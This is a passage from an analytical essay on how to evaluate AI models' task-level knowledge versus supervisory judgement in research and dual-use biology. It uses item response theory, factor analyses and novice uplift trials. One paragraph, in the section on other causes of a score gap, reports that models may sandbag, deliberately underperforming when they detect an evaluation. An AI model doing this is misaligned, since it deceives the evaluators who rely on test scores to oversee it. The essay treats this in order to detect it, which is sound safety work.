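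Judgement about which flaws matter most is also hard to score. If a plan has one fatal flaw and nine trivial ones, a review that lists all ten would get full marks under an ordinary rubric, even if it listed the fatal flaw seventh. But a technician who reads that review may work on the trivial flaws first. Evaluators could test this better by asking the model which flaw the technician should fix first, and whether the plan should go ahead without that fix.

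### Deciding what to pursue

Researchers must repeatedly decide whether an idea deserves more time. AI research is a convenient place to test this judgement, since an agent can do most of the work on a computer. Dangerous-capability evaluations also cover AI research itself. OpenAI assesses its models for AI self-improvement as well as for biology and cybersecurity, and judged that Astra did not reach the "High" threshold for self-improvement.

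In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used what they called shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had researchers who wrote the paper grade the result as they would a conference submission. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent couldn't find the answer online. The graders had already spent months on the same question.

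They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The second was about how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data that differ from what it learnt from. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and extra computing power for experiments.

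The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for things like a software bug and an extended deadline. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 and the tables paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The reviewers objected mainly to the agent's choice of experiments and the conclusions it drew. David Africa, an author of the original personas study, called the methodological choices "bizarre". The agent used a few hand-picked traits and little data, without justifying either. In the tables paper, the agent tried a handful of signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who worked on the original, called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow, so poor judgement wasn't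 the only reason for the scores.

The agents' records show how they made these poor decisions. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, following encouraging early results. The tables agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, often based on experiments too small to be conclusive. It never tried a fundamentally new approach, although it had 110 hours left. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

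Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents often revised individual experiments but never abandoned the project's basic approach, despite criticism from the AI reviewers available to them. One reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, did not recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but it listed them among minor complaints, and the agents treated all the complaints as similarly important. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

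Some of the failures do not concern supervisory judgement. The agents also exceeded the conference's page limit and forgot instructions from early in the run, which seems closer to a failure of memory. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about what caused the rest. Some attribute them to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents reasoned badly or became locked into an early belief.

Two rejections are very weak evidence about how often agents would fail. An agent that could produce an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four. Two failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. Reviewers also reject many human papers, and no human researcher was given the same question and six days for comparison.

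The test may have been harsh. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards claiming a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some leading members of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

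The agents' behaviour is more persuasive than the count. Both agents gave up good ideas after weak experiments, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, it made many of the same mistakes. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. The engineering result is also informative because it was unexpected. Of the eleven coauthors who answered the question, nine had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve. However, the findings cover two questions and models from mid-2026, and stronger models have since appeared.

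### Doing research and directing it

AI developers make a similar distinction when they report how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

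By this definition, the intern has task-level knowledge and probably does some procedure selection, but people keep most of the supervisory judgement. OpenAI's claim is consistent with the rejection of the two papers, because their questions were open-ended and OpenAI claims success only on well-defined ones.

OpenAI's figures also give some idea of how much supervision the intern needs. In August 2026, agents in its research organisation worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents and, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* also notes, does not mean that agents could replace each researcher three times over. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

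OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. High-level planning made up a minimal share. However, OpenAI measured the shares in tokens, and decisions take few words. "Stop this experiment" is three words and may redirect a month of computing, while the experiment's code may run to thousands of lines. An agent could therefore take over many important decisions before the planning share rose noticeably. It would be better to count decisions and record whether a person or an agent made each one.

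Anthropic similarly believes that people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising when an approach is a dead end, according to gentic.news, a news site. But it has evidence that models are improving at smaller decisions. It compared the next step that a model proposed in a research session with the one a person had chosen. Its best model in November 2025 made the better choice in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview did so in 64% in April 2026.

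The 51% result means the model and the people were about equal, so the later figure is a substantial improvement if the comparison was fair. That improvement is consistent with what Kirgis and colleagues saw, since their agents also made sensible local changes. But a model could choose the better next step two times out of three and still spend all week on a project it should have abandoned on the first day.

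gentic.news also reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest open-ended tasks in May 2026. This seems hard to reconcile with two rejections out of two. The tasks may have been much shorter than a research project, and the standard was different: Kirgis and colleagues note that a language model judged the "open-ended" sessions that Anthropic cites, whereas their own graders had spent months on the question.

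Both companies' figures are self-reported, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying work. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Excluding them is reasonable for tracking coding, but probably removes many of the tasks that depend most on judgement.

Anthropic's experience suggests one way to observe supervision without rating it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck at the company. If agents took over the judgement involved, people would have less code to review or could approve it faster without letting more mistakes through. The number of mistakes matters because a tired reviewer could clear the queue just as well by approving everything.

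### Scoring without an agreed answer

Most of the tests described so far avoid disputed judgements. Wang and colleagues include only tasks with a single answer that software can check, and Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes in real research can be ambiguous or impossible to verify. Evaluators who test only decisions that are easy to mark learn little about many of the decisions that supervisors find hard.

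Experts often disagree on questions of supervisory judgement. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A single reviewer's verdict on an AI-written paper is therefore a poor answer key unless the paper is very good or very bad.

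One alternative is to ask a panel and credit each answer in proportion to how many members chose it. Suppose ten technicians consider the pH meter that read 7.0 at nine o'clock and 7.4 at ten. Seven would remeasure every sample from that hour, two would remeasure only the later ones, and one would accept the results. If the most popular answer earns one point, the others earn 2/7 and 1/7. Every defensible answer then earns some credit, and the scoring reflects the experts' disagreement.

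Scoring a model against this panel of experts can make it look better than it is. A model could score 100% by always predicting the most popular answer, and would then seem to outperform the experts, who average 77%. A model would also lose points whenever it was right and the majority was wrong. Panel scores are best for detecting decisions that almost no expert would defend.

Evaluators could instead grade a decision by its outcome, but a sensible decision can still turn out badly. Suppose the evidence gives a project an 80% chance of success, and the supervisor sensibly continues. One time in five the project will fail, and the decision will be marked wrong. Over 100 such decisions, the sensible supervisor would be marked right about 80 times and one who always stopped about 20 times. That difference would be obvious, but evaluations of research projects rarely have 100 cases.

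The antibody task shows how to separate a decision from its outcome. The confirmatory experiment eventually supported the antibody, so the agents that had rejected it reached the wrong verdict and were also wrong not to wait. Had the experiment gone the other way, their verdict would have been correct, but waiting would still have been the better decision on the evidence available. Graders should therefore see what the candidate saw but not know the experiment's result.

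When outcomes do become known, evaluators can ask for probabilities in advance and use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. For projects that succeed 80% of the time, a candidate who always says 80% averages

0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16.

A candidate who says 100% averages 0.20, and one who says 50% averages 0.25. The score therefore penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution. But it applies only to projects that someone carries out. When a supervisor stops a project, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded, unless the evaluator continues some of the stopped projects.

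Graders may also reward an explanation instead of the decision. Opus 5 named the missing experiment and then rejected the antibody. A rubric with points for identifying gaps in the evidence would have given it credit, but the software gave it none because the decision was wrong. Open-ended work may have no such check, and a fluent, confident argument could persuade a human or AI grader that a bad decision was sound. Style can also count against a candidate. Africa complained, among other things, that the personas paper was heavily hedged.

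The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations have not yet shown that they can tell good research from bad. They mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and a more lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't know from two bad papers whether the stricter reviewers recognised poor quality or would have rejected any paper. Including a few good human papers would have helped to settle this.

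Evaluators can test whether style influences a grader by writing the same decision in a confident version and a cautious one, with the same facts and stated probability. Both versions should get the same mark. Evaluators can also have the grader mark the decision before seeing the explanation, and mark the explanation separately. Separate marks are more useful than their average because they show when a candidate explains the evidence well but decides badly.

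## Whether the scores show separate abilities

A test writer can correctly label questions "task-level" or "supervisory" even if AI models have no separate ability for each. A model that gets 80% of step questions and 50% of judgement questions right may have weak judgement, or the judgement questions may just be harder. An evaluator needs to know which, because if one ability produces both scores, the evaluator can use a test of steps to predict how well a model will judge, but if there are two abilities, the evaluator has to test both.

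### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory puts ability and difficulty on the same scale. In its two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

- *P* is the probability that this test-taker answers this question correctly.
- *θ* (theta) is the test-taker's ability.
- *b* is the question's difficulty, which is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%.
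- *a* is the question's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.
- exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

Only the difference between *θ* and *b* matters, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a model with *θ* = 0 still has some ability. An evaluator records whether each model got each question right, and software estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make this record most probable. A question that every model gets right doesn't show which model is better. According to a talk at AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, a negative *a* means stronger models do worse on a question, which may point to a fault in the question.

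In a hypothetical test, models differ in only one ability. Every question has *a* = 1.5, the step questions have *b* = 0, and the judgement questions have *b* = 1.

| Model | Step questions (*b* = 0) | Judgement questions (*b* = 1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, *θ* = 1 | 82% | 50% | 32 points |
| Stronger, *θ* = 3 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

In this example, there is no separate ability to judge, and the stronger model has more of the one ability. Even so, the weaker model seems to have a particular problem with judgement that the stronger one has overcome. So neither a gap between levels nor the closing of that gap from one generation of models to the next proves that there are two abilities.

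Evaluators can compare gaps more fairly with log-odds. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and rearranging the formula gives

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a*(*θ* − *b*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from a step question to a judgement question lowers this quantity by 1.5 for both models, because *θ* cancels out. If there is only one ability and all questions discriminate equally, the gap in log-odds should be the same for every model, even though the gap in percentage points is not.

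A real test, BioMysteryBench, shows a similar pattern. It has 99 questions on real biological data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. Each of 76 questions was solved by at least one expert, and no expert solved the other 23.

| Model | Experts solved | No expert solved | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
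| Mythos Preview | 82.6% | 29.6% | 53.0 | 2.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 36.8% | 5.2% | 31.6 | 2.36 |

The stronger model's score fell by far more percentage points on the hard questions than the weaker model's did, but the two drops were almost equal in log-odds. Anthropic divided the questions by whether experts could solve them, and both sets let the model choose its method. A gap of 53 points can therefore arise even when the question sets were not designed to require different levels of judgement.

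Two models from one developer are weak evidence for a general rule, though, and the close match is partly luck. If Haiku made five attempts at each hard question, its 5.2% represents six successes, and two more would have reduced its gap to about 2.05. The formula is also exact only when all the questions in a set are equally difficult, and the difficulty surely varies within each set.

### What would be evidence of two abilities

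If every question has a positive *a*, a model with a higher *θ* is more likely to answer each one correctly. So if the questions measure only one ability, the model that scores higher on steps should also score higher on judgement, apart from luck. If one model reliably scored higher on steps and another on judgement, that would be evidence of a second ability.

Some models will swap ranks by chance, since 20 models form 190 pairs and many of these will be close in score. The evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison on new questions. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on the antibody task, which the generally stronger Claude Opus 5 always failed, but this striking reversal comes from one hand-picked task. GPT-6 Astra and human experts also swapped ranks between two troubleshooting tests, but both tests concern supervisory judgement, so this doesn't show that the levels are separate.

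Evaluators can also compare how well models with one and two abilities predict answers. A common two-ability formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ − *d*))),

where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the two abilities, *a*₁ and *a*₂ describe how much the question depends on each, and *d* reflects its difficulty. This version has more numbers to adjust, so it will always fit the existing answers at least as well as the simpler one. A fair comparison hides some of the answers, say a tenth, fits both versions to the rest, and checks which predicts the hidden ones better.

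Even if a statistical model with two abilities fits the scores better, the second ability could be reading images or writing code rather than judgement. The evaluator therefore has to check whether judgement questions depend mainly on one ability and step questions on the other.

Matched pairs of questions can rule out some of these alternatives. The two questions in a pair use the same case and scoring, and differ only in whether the evaluator supplies the procedure. One version might read, "This sample contains a reducing agent. Measure its protein with the Bradford assay." The other would omit "with the Bradford assay". For supervisory judgement, one version could give the diagnosis and ask for the repair, while the other could give only the readings. RAND's test of tool selection had no such pairs.

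Suppose three models answer 200 matched pairs.

| Model | Procedure supplied | Procedure left open | Successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| C | 60% | 54% | 90% |

The differences between the models are better evidence of separate abilities than a drop in their average score. Any model is likely to score lower when it has to choose the procedure, because choosing adds a chance to go wrong. A and B carry out a given procedure equally well, but A loses half its successes when it has to choose one and B loses a tenth. C scores 20 points below A when given the procedure and 14 points above A when not. With 200 pairs, neither difference is likely to be due to chance, so one ability could not easily explain these scores.

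The step and judgement questions also need to overlap in difficulty. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied item response theory to tests in four domains, including science and computer security. Within each domain, the tests occupied distinct ranges of difficulty, and later models came close to the maximum on the easier ones. If every strong model scores 99% on steps, evaluators can't tell which is better at steps, so they can't see whether the order changes on judgement. To avoid this, they can write easy and hard questions at each level:

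| Level | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Task-level knowledge | What to do with a pH electrode between samples | The incubation time for a rare variant of an assay |
| Supervisory judgement | What to do about a reading far above the highest standard | Which results to keep after a meter has drifted |

### What studies of many models have found

Most large studies use factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why certain scores rise and fall together. Their results mostly support the idea of one general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores.

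Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reached a similar figure with 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Across the 96 model configurations scored on every benchmark, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. The standard rules for counting factors indicated only one, and the four work-related benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. Both studies took their scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

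A general factor can also appear because models improve at everything over time, just as shoe size and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Zhu found that a model's release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor. After he adjusted the scores for date, the factor's share fell by 14.9 points to about 60%. This share is still large, so even among models released at the same time, some tend to be generally stronger than others.

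Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either one factor or three. With the linear methods that predicted best, three factors predicted the four work-related benchmarks slightly better, by about 4% of the variation in scores. With methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted them better. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better under the linear methods. The scores may therefore reflect more than one ability, but the extra ones don't correspond to the division between academic and work-related tests.

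Tests of task-level knowledge and judgement might not measure two separate abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that researchers tried to group the parts of a public leaderboard under ability labels that made sense to people, but the models' scores did not fit those groups acceptably. The researchers settled on one factor that affected every score and another that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

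Some evidence points to specialisation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one number per model predicts most benchmark scores well, but it cites a separate analysis in which Burnham found a second pattern. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models often combine strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. One ability can't explain this kind of change in rank, but the pattern separates subjects and types of input, not levels of work.

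Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found a clearer separation by analysing individual questions. They used 192 models' answers to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks, which covered complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and answering truthfully. They found three underlying abilities, which three fixed tests of 25 questions each could then recover. Item response theory can therefore detect several abilities in language models where they exist, and a short test may be enough to measure each. But whether a model refuses harmless requests has little to do with whether it can choose an assay, so these results don't settle how many abilities skilled work requires.

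These studies grouped questions by subject, behaviour or general cognitive skill. To test the levels directly, a study would have to label each question by whether it supplies the procedure and the facts of a case, then use the labels in the analysis.

### Recent gains on dual-use biology questions

RAND's August 2026 study is more closely related to dangerous-capability evaluations. Ellison and colleagues combined item response theory with a taxonomy for interpreting benchmark tasks in dual-use biology, which can be used for good or harm. They wanted to find out what they could learn from benchmark data about abilities that AI has only recently gained. Some tasks were uninformative, as mentioned earlier, but others still separated stronger models from weaker ones. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risk.

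This matters for deciding which tasks to keep, but it is evidence about difficulty. It doesn't show separate abilities, because a single ability would produce the same concentration of gains. In the invented example above, replacing the weaker model with the stronger one would raise scores by 17 points on the easy questions and 45 on the hard ones, because the easy questions left less room for improvement.

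A task's relevance to risk also doesn't make it a test of judgement. A question about the one obscure detail that an experienced team lacks could be difficult and relevant, yet test only task-level knowledge. Ellison and colleagues' findings would be evidence about the distinction between task-level knowledge and judgement if they showed larger gains on judgement questions than on equally difficult step questions.

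The wider history of biology benchmarks isn't evidence of separate levels either. The rapid saturation that Ho and Berg describe extended to benchmarks designed to measure practical laboratory skills. If tests of textbook knowledge had saturated while tests of practical skill had not, that would have been some evidence of two abilities.

BenchMIRT, a method from the non-profit research institute Ai2, could help show whether the scores reflect separate abilities, because it estimates several abilities at once from answers to individual questions. Ai2 used it and found that scores on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, track general reasoning. Most WMDP questions appear to test task-level knowledge, so this is some evidence that recall and reasoning are correlated. The result also illustrates that a test's name is a poor guide to which abilities explain the differences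 in models' scores.

### Other causes of a gap

Even convincing evidence of a second ability in the data may have nothing to do with judgement, because memorised answers, question format, refusals and deliberate underperformance can all make a model's scores differ between levels.

A model that has seen a judgement question and its answer can pass by recall, which raises its judgement score and could hide a real weakness. Item response theory can help detect such cases because it gives the chance that a model of known ability will pass each question. For example, a model with ability *θ* = 0 should pass about 1% of questions with difficulty *b* = 3 and discrimination *a* = 1.5. If it passes five out of 20 such questions, it may have seen those five before. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes using such unexpected patterns to flag cheating or careless answers.

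However, a model with average knowledge and excellent judgement would also unexpectedly pass hard questions. Changing the facts of each question, as the NRC does when it reuses old ones, would help distinguish the two cases.

Keeping questions private also helps. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with a US government centre. Scale's Max Fenkell said models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so the company made sure models had never seen these questions.

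Question format affects scores because guessing helps more on some formats than on others. Stanford AIMS Lab's online textbook describes a third parameter for guessing, which sets a minimum chance of success (about 25% with four options). Without guessing, a weak model with *θ* = −1 in the earlier example would get 18% of the step questions and 5% of the judgement questions right, a gap of about 14 points. If the step questions were multiple-choice and the judgement questions required written answers, it would score 39% and 5%. The gap would grow to 34 points with no change in the model's abilities. Using the same format for both kinds of question avoids this distortion.

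Refusals can make two models change rank between steps and judgement even when each model is equally able at both levels. Suppose one model can correctly answer 80% of the questions at each level but refuses 30% of the judgement questions because they describe a worrying scenario. If refusals count as failures, it scores 80% on steps and 56% on judgement. A second model that refuses nothing and gets 70% right at each level would rank below the first on steps but above it on judgement.

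Ai2 notes that WMDP gives the same score to an AI model that refuses a question as to one that doesn't know the answer. With this kind of scoring, a statistical model could find a second "ability" that is really willingness to answer, and a sound question could get a negative *a* because newer AI models refuse more. Evaluators should therefore check whether the second ability follows refusal rates. They can also measure caution separately, as LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* does by pairing tests of capability and caution.

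Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models may also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, when they detect an evaluation. Failing easy questions while passing hard ones would look suspicious, but a model that consistently answered like a weaker one would just get a lower *θ*. If a model sandbagged only on questions that looked dangerous, its scores could suggest a weakness at whichever level had more of those questions. Comparing its answers with those it gave to harmless questions of the same level and similar difficulty would help, unless it recognised those as part of an evaluation too.

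### Whether a supervisor must know the steps

In many careers, people supervise work only after years of doing it. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to an apprenticeship, in which people learn by watching someone else, fail repeatedly under a mentor, and later teach the next person. An employer can therefore assume that a good laboratory supervisor knows, or once knew, most of the steps. The NRC doesn't rely on this assumption even for people. It requires senior operators to show that they also know the operators' material.

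AI models don't have this work history. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, point out that employers usually look for what distinguishes candidates, because they can assume that adults have basic perception, reasoning and communication skills. They can't assume the same of AI models, because of the kind of unevenness that Fang and colleagues call an "ability inversion".

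Prunty and colleagues built profiles of six AI systems across 18 capabilities, such as kinds of memory, control of attention and social understanding. A language model used written descriptions of levels from 0 to 5 to rate how much of each capability a benchmark question demands. The researchers then estimated each system's capabilities from the questions it passed and failed. The estimates varied more between capabilities than between model families.

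This suggests how uneven profiles could be consistent with the evidence for one general ability. If all models are good at recalling facts and poor at checking their work, their ranking will rarely change from one skill to the other. Checking will then appear difficult in an analysis of models alone, and the scores may fit a single ability. Adding people could change the result, because they might find checking easy and recall hard, and no single value of *b* would then be right for both groups.

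Some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI, which doesn't fit a single scale of difficulty. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore uses four abilities instead of one for a group that includes both models and people. Even if one ability is enough to rank models, evaluators can't assume that a model has the same mix of skills as a person with the same score.

The unevenness that Prunty and colleagues found may partly reflect how they measured it. They defined each capability's levels separately, guided by how many people would reach them, so level 4 for memory may not be exactly comparable with level 4 for social understanding. Their 18 capabilities are also broader than the levels of work, and checking a doubtful protein reading would probably use several of them.

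SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of an AI model and found strong high-level reasoning but blind spots on dual-use topics. It still concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical biosecurity concern. An expert could supply the missing knowledge and use the model's reasoning. Unlearning could deliberately produce the same combination of strong reasoning and missing knowledge.

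Other evidence suggests that the human pattern often holds for models too. The average correlation between benchmarks in Zhu's study was 0.79, so a model that is strong on one is usually strong on others. Some supervision also requires knowing the steps, since a model can't notice a missing step unless it knows or can work out that the step belongs there. But a correlation of 0.79 leaves more than a third of the variation in one benchmark's rankings unexplained by another's, and it describes models in general, so it is not enough to infer what a particular model knows about a particular procedure.

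Human trials also give reason to doubt that a model that diagnoses problems well will also guide a beginner well. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that in the laboratory trial with novices described earlier, four participants with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". By contrast, a person who outscored experts on the Virology Capabilities Test by as much as recent models do would seem an excellent mentor for a beginner.

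The comparison is imperfect because the trial used older models, and the novices may have described their problems badly or failed to follow good advice. The wrong answers could also have been about steps, choices or diagnoses. A better test would ask the same model, in separate sessions, to diagnose a fault in each of 100 procedures and to write out the steps of each. If the model diagnosed 60 faults correctly but could write out the steps for only 45 of those procedures, it would have diagnosed 15 faults without being able to recall the procedure. Experts should answer the same questions, because a supervisor who hasn't done lab work for 20 years might also have 15 such cases.

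## What follows from testing the wrong level

Evaluators who test one level of work and draw conclusions about another can raise a false alarm or give false reassurance. A false alarm occurs when they judge a model dangerous because it knows the steps, but the people in the threat model couldn't use those steps. If the people in the threat model already have good judgement, evaluators give false reassurance by judging a model safe because its own judgement is poor.

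### Two arguments that depend on the user

A false alarm comes from reasoning like this:

1. The model can supply the steps of a dangerous procedure.
2. Anyone who has the steps can carry out the procedure.
3. The model therefore makes the harm much more likely.

A test of knowledge of task steps is evidence only for premise 1. Premise 2 is roughly true of experienced technicians but usually false of beginners, who may follow an unsuitable procedure perfectly or carry on for a week after the work has failed.

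False reassurance comes from a similar argument:

1. The model often chooses the wrong procedure and misses signs of failure.
2. Nobody can succeed with the model's help unless it does these things well.
3. The model therefore makes the harm hardly any more likely.

This time premise 2 is roughly true of beginners and false of people who can choose and supervise for themselves. The laboratory head described earlier, who stopped doing lab work twenty years ago, may need only the incubation times. A colleague may know everything the work requires and lack only time. An agent that can write forty routine analysis scripts overnight saves her weeks of work, even if it cannot judge which analysis is worth doing.

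In both arguments, the test behind premise 1 could be flawless. The mistake is in the assumption about the user, so better grading or more questions would not fix it.

### A worked example

Suppose a job succeeds only if someone gets the steps right, chooses a suitable procedure and supervises the work well. If these three are independent, the chance of success is the product of their probabilities. Suppose also that a person with a model uses the better ability at each level, their own or the model's.

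| | Steps | Choice | Supervision | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.108 |
| Novice alone | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Novice with the model | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.108 |
| Experienced person alone | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.486 |
| Experienced person with the model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |

The model multiplies the novice's chance of success by 36 and the experienced person's by only 1.5, but the novice gains 10.5 percentage points while the experienced person gains 24.3. Which increase matters more depends on how many people of each kind would try. If 1,000 novices and ten experienced people each tried once, the expected number of successes would rise from 3 to 108 among the novices and from about 5 to 7 among the experienced people.

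Changing the model's abilities shows how each test can mislead.

| Model's steps, choice and supervision | Novice with the model | Experienced person with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 (the original) | 0.108 | 0.729 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 (knows steps, judges badly) | 0.009 | 0.729 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 (judges well, forgets steps) | 0.320 | 0.486 |

Neither a test of steps nor a test of judgement is the cautious choice for every user, because each can miss help that a model gives to some of them. The model that judges badly would get 90% on a test of steps. That score would be a false alarm about novices, who still fail 99 times in 100, but a fair warning about experienced people. A test of judgement would give the same model 10% and miss the help it gives experienced people. The model that forgets steps would get a mediocre 50% on a test of steps, which would miss a novice's rise from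 0.3% to 32%. A test of judgement would raise a false alarm about experienced people, who gain nothing from this model.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives estimates with a similar pattern. It estimates how many people could do the laboratory part of an attack by an individual or very small group, with and without a capable future AI system.

| Group | Size | Able without AI | Able with AI | Extra people able |
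|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 30,000 |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 2 million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 1.8 million |

The PhDs gain the most percentage points, but the number of able people grows far more in the two less-trained groups because they are so much larger. The graduates' 11% comes from how Righetti defines his threshold and is not a forecast. He supposes a trial in which an extra 10% of such graduates succeed, then works out what this would mean for risk. The other percentages are largely his own judgement, although six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the analysis and reached similar overall estimates.

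The worked example allows only one attempt. With ten independent attempts, the novice's chance of at least one success would rise from 3% without the model to 68% with it (1 − 0.892¹⁰ ≈ 0.68), while the experienced person would be almost certain to succeed either way. The novice would then have the larger gain by both measures. Real attempts aren't independent, since a novice who has chosen the wrong method will probably choose it again, so ten tries would raise the chance of success by less than this.

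### Whether novices use what the model knows

The most doubtful assumption in the example is that people use the better ability at each level, whether their own or the model's. This requires them to recognise when the model is better and to get its best answer out of it. Researchers can check this by testing the model alone, people alone, and people with the model, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends.

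In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026), ten people without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with several AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computer tasks, each under only one of these conditions. The study used eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest.

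Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but they report the confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) for an odds ratio. The gain is large by either measure. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models outperformed experts who had only the internet.

But the models often did better without the novices. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 25% and models alone scored 49%. The novices evidently did not always use the model's answer when it was better than their own. If the novice in the example followed the model only half the time at each level, the chances of success at the three levels would be 0.6, 0.25 and 0.2. The overall chance would still rise tenfold, but to 3% instead of 10.8%.

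On one test, Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. This could mean that people and models do better together on some problems, but the result is weak evidence because a few participants found questions from the test posted in full online.

The only task set on which models did not help was a long virology exercise, where novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the exercise was based on, and they suspect that this left less for the models to add. This fits the idea that uplift depends on what the user already has. But the researchers had also accidentally omitted part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so other explanations are possible.

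The researchers did not divide their questions by level, but they looked at how models helped. Only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful form of help, yet access to models raised the share of responses with a major error correction by an estimated 37 percentage points. The researchers think these corrections may account for more of the improvement in scores than explanations or information do. If so, much of the uplift came from something like supervisory judgement. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 6 to 67 points, and the researchers used a language model to interpret the participants' answers.

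### Novices in a laboratory

The laboratory trial described earlier, by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), tested physical work. The researchers randomly assigned the 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They therefore had to work at all three levels, and also needed manual skill.

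Three of the five tasks, including growing cells and joining pieces of DNA, made up the core workflow. Four people with models (5.2% of their group) and five without (6.6%) completed it.

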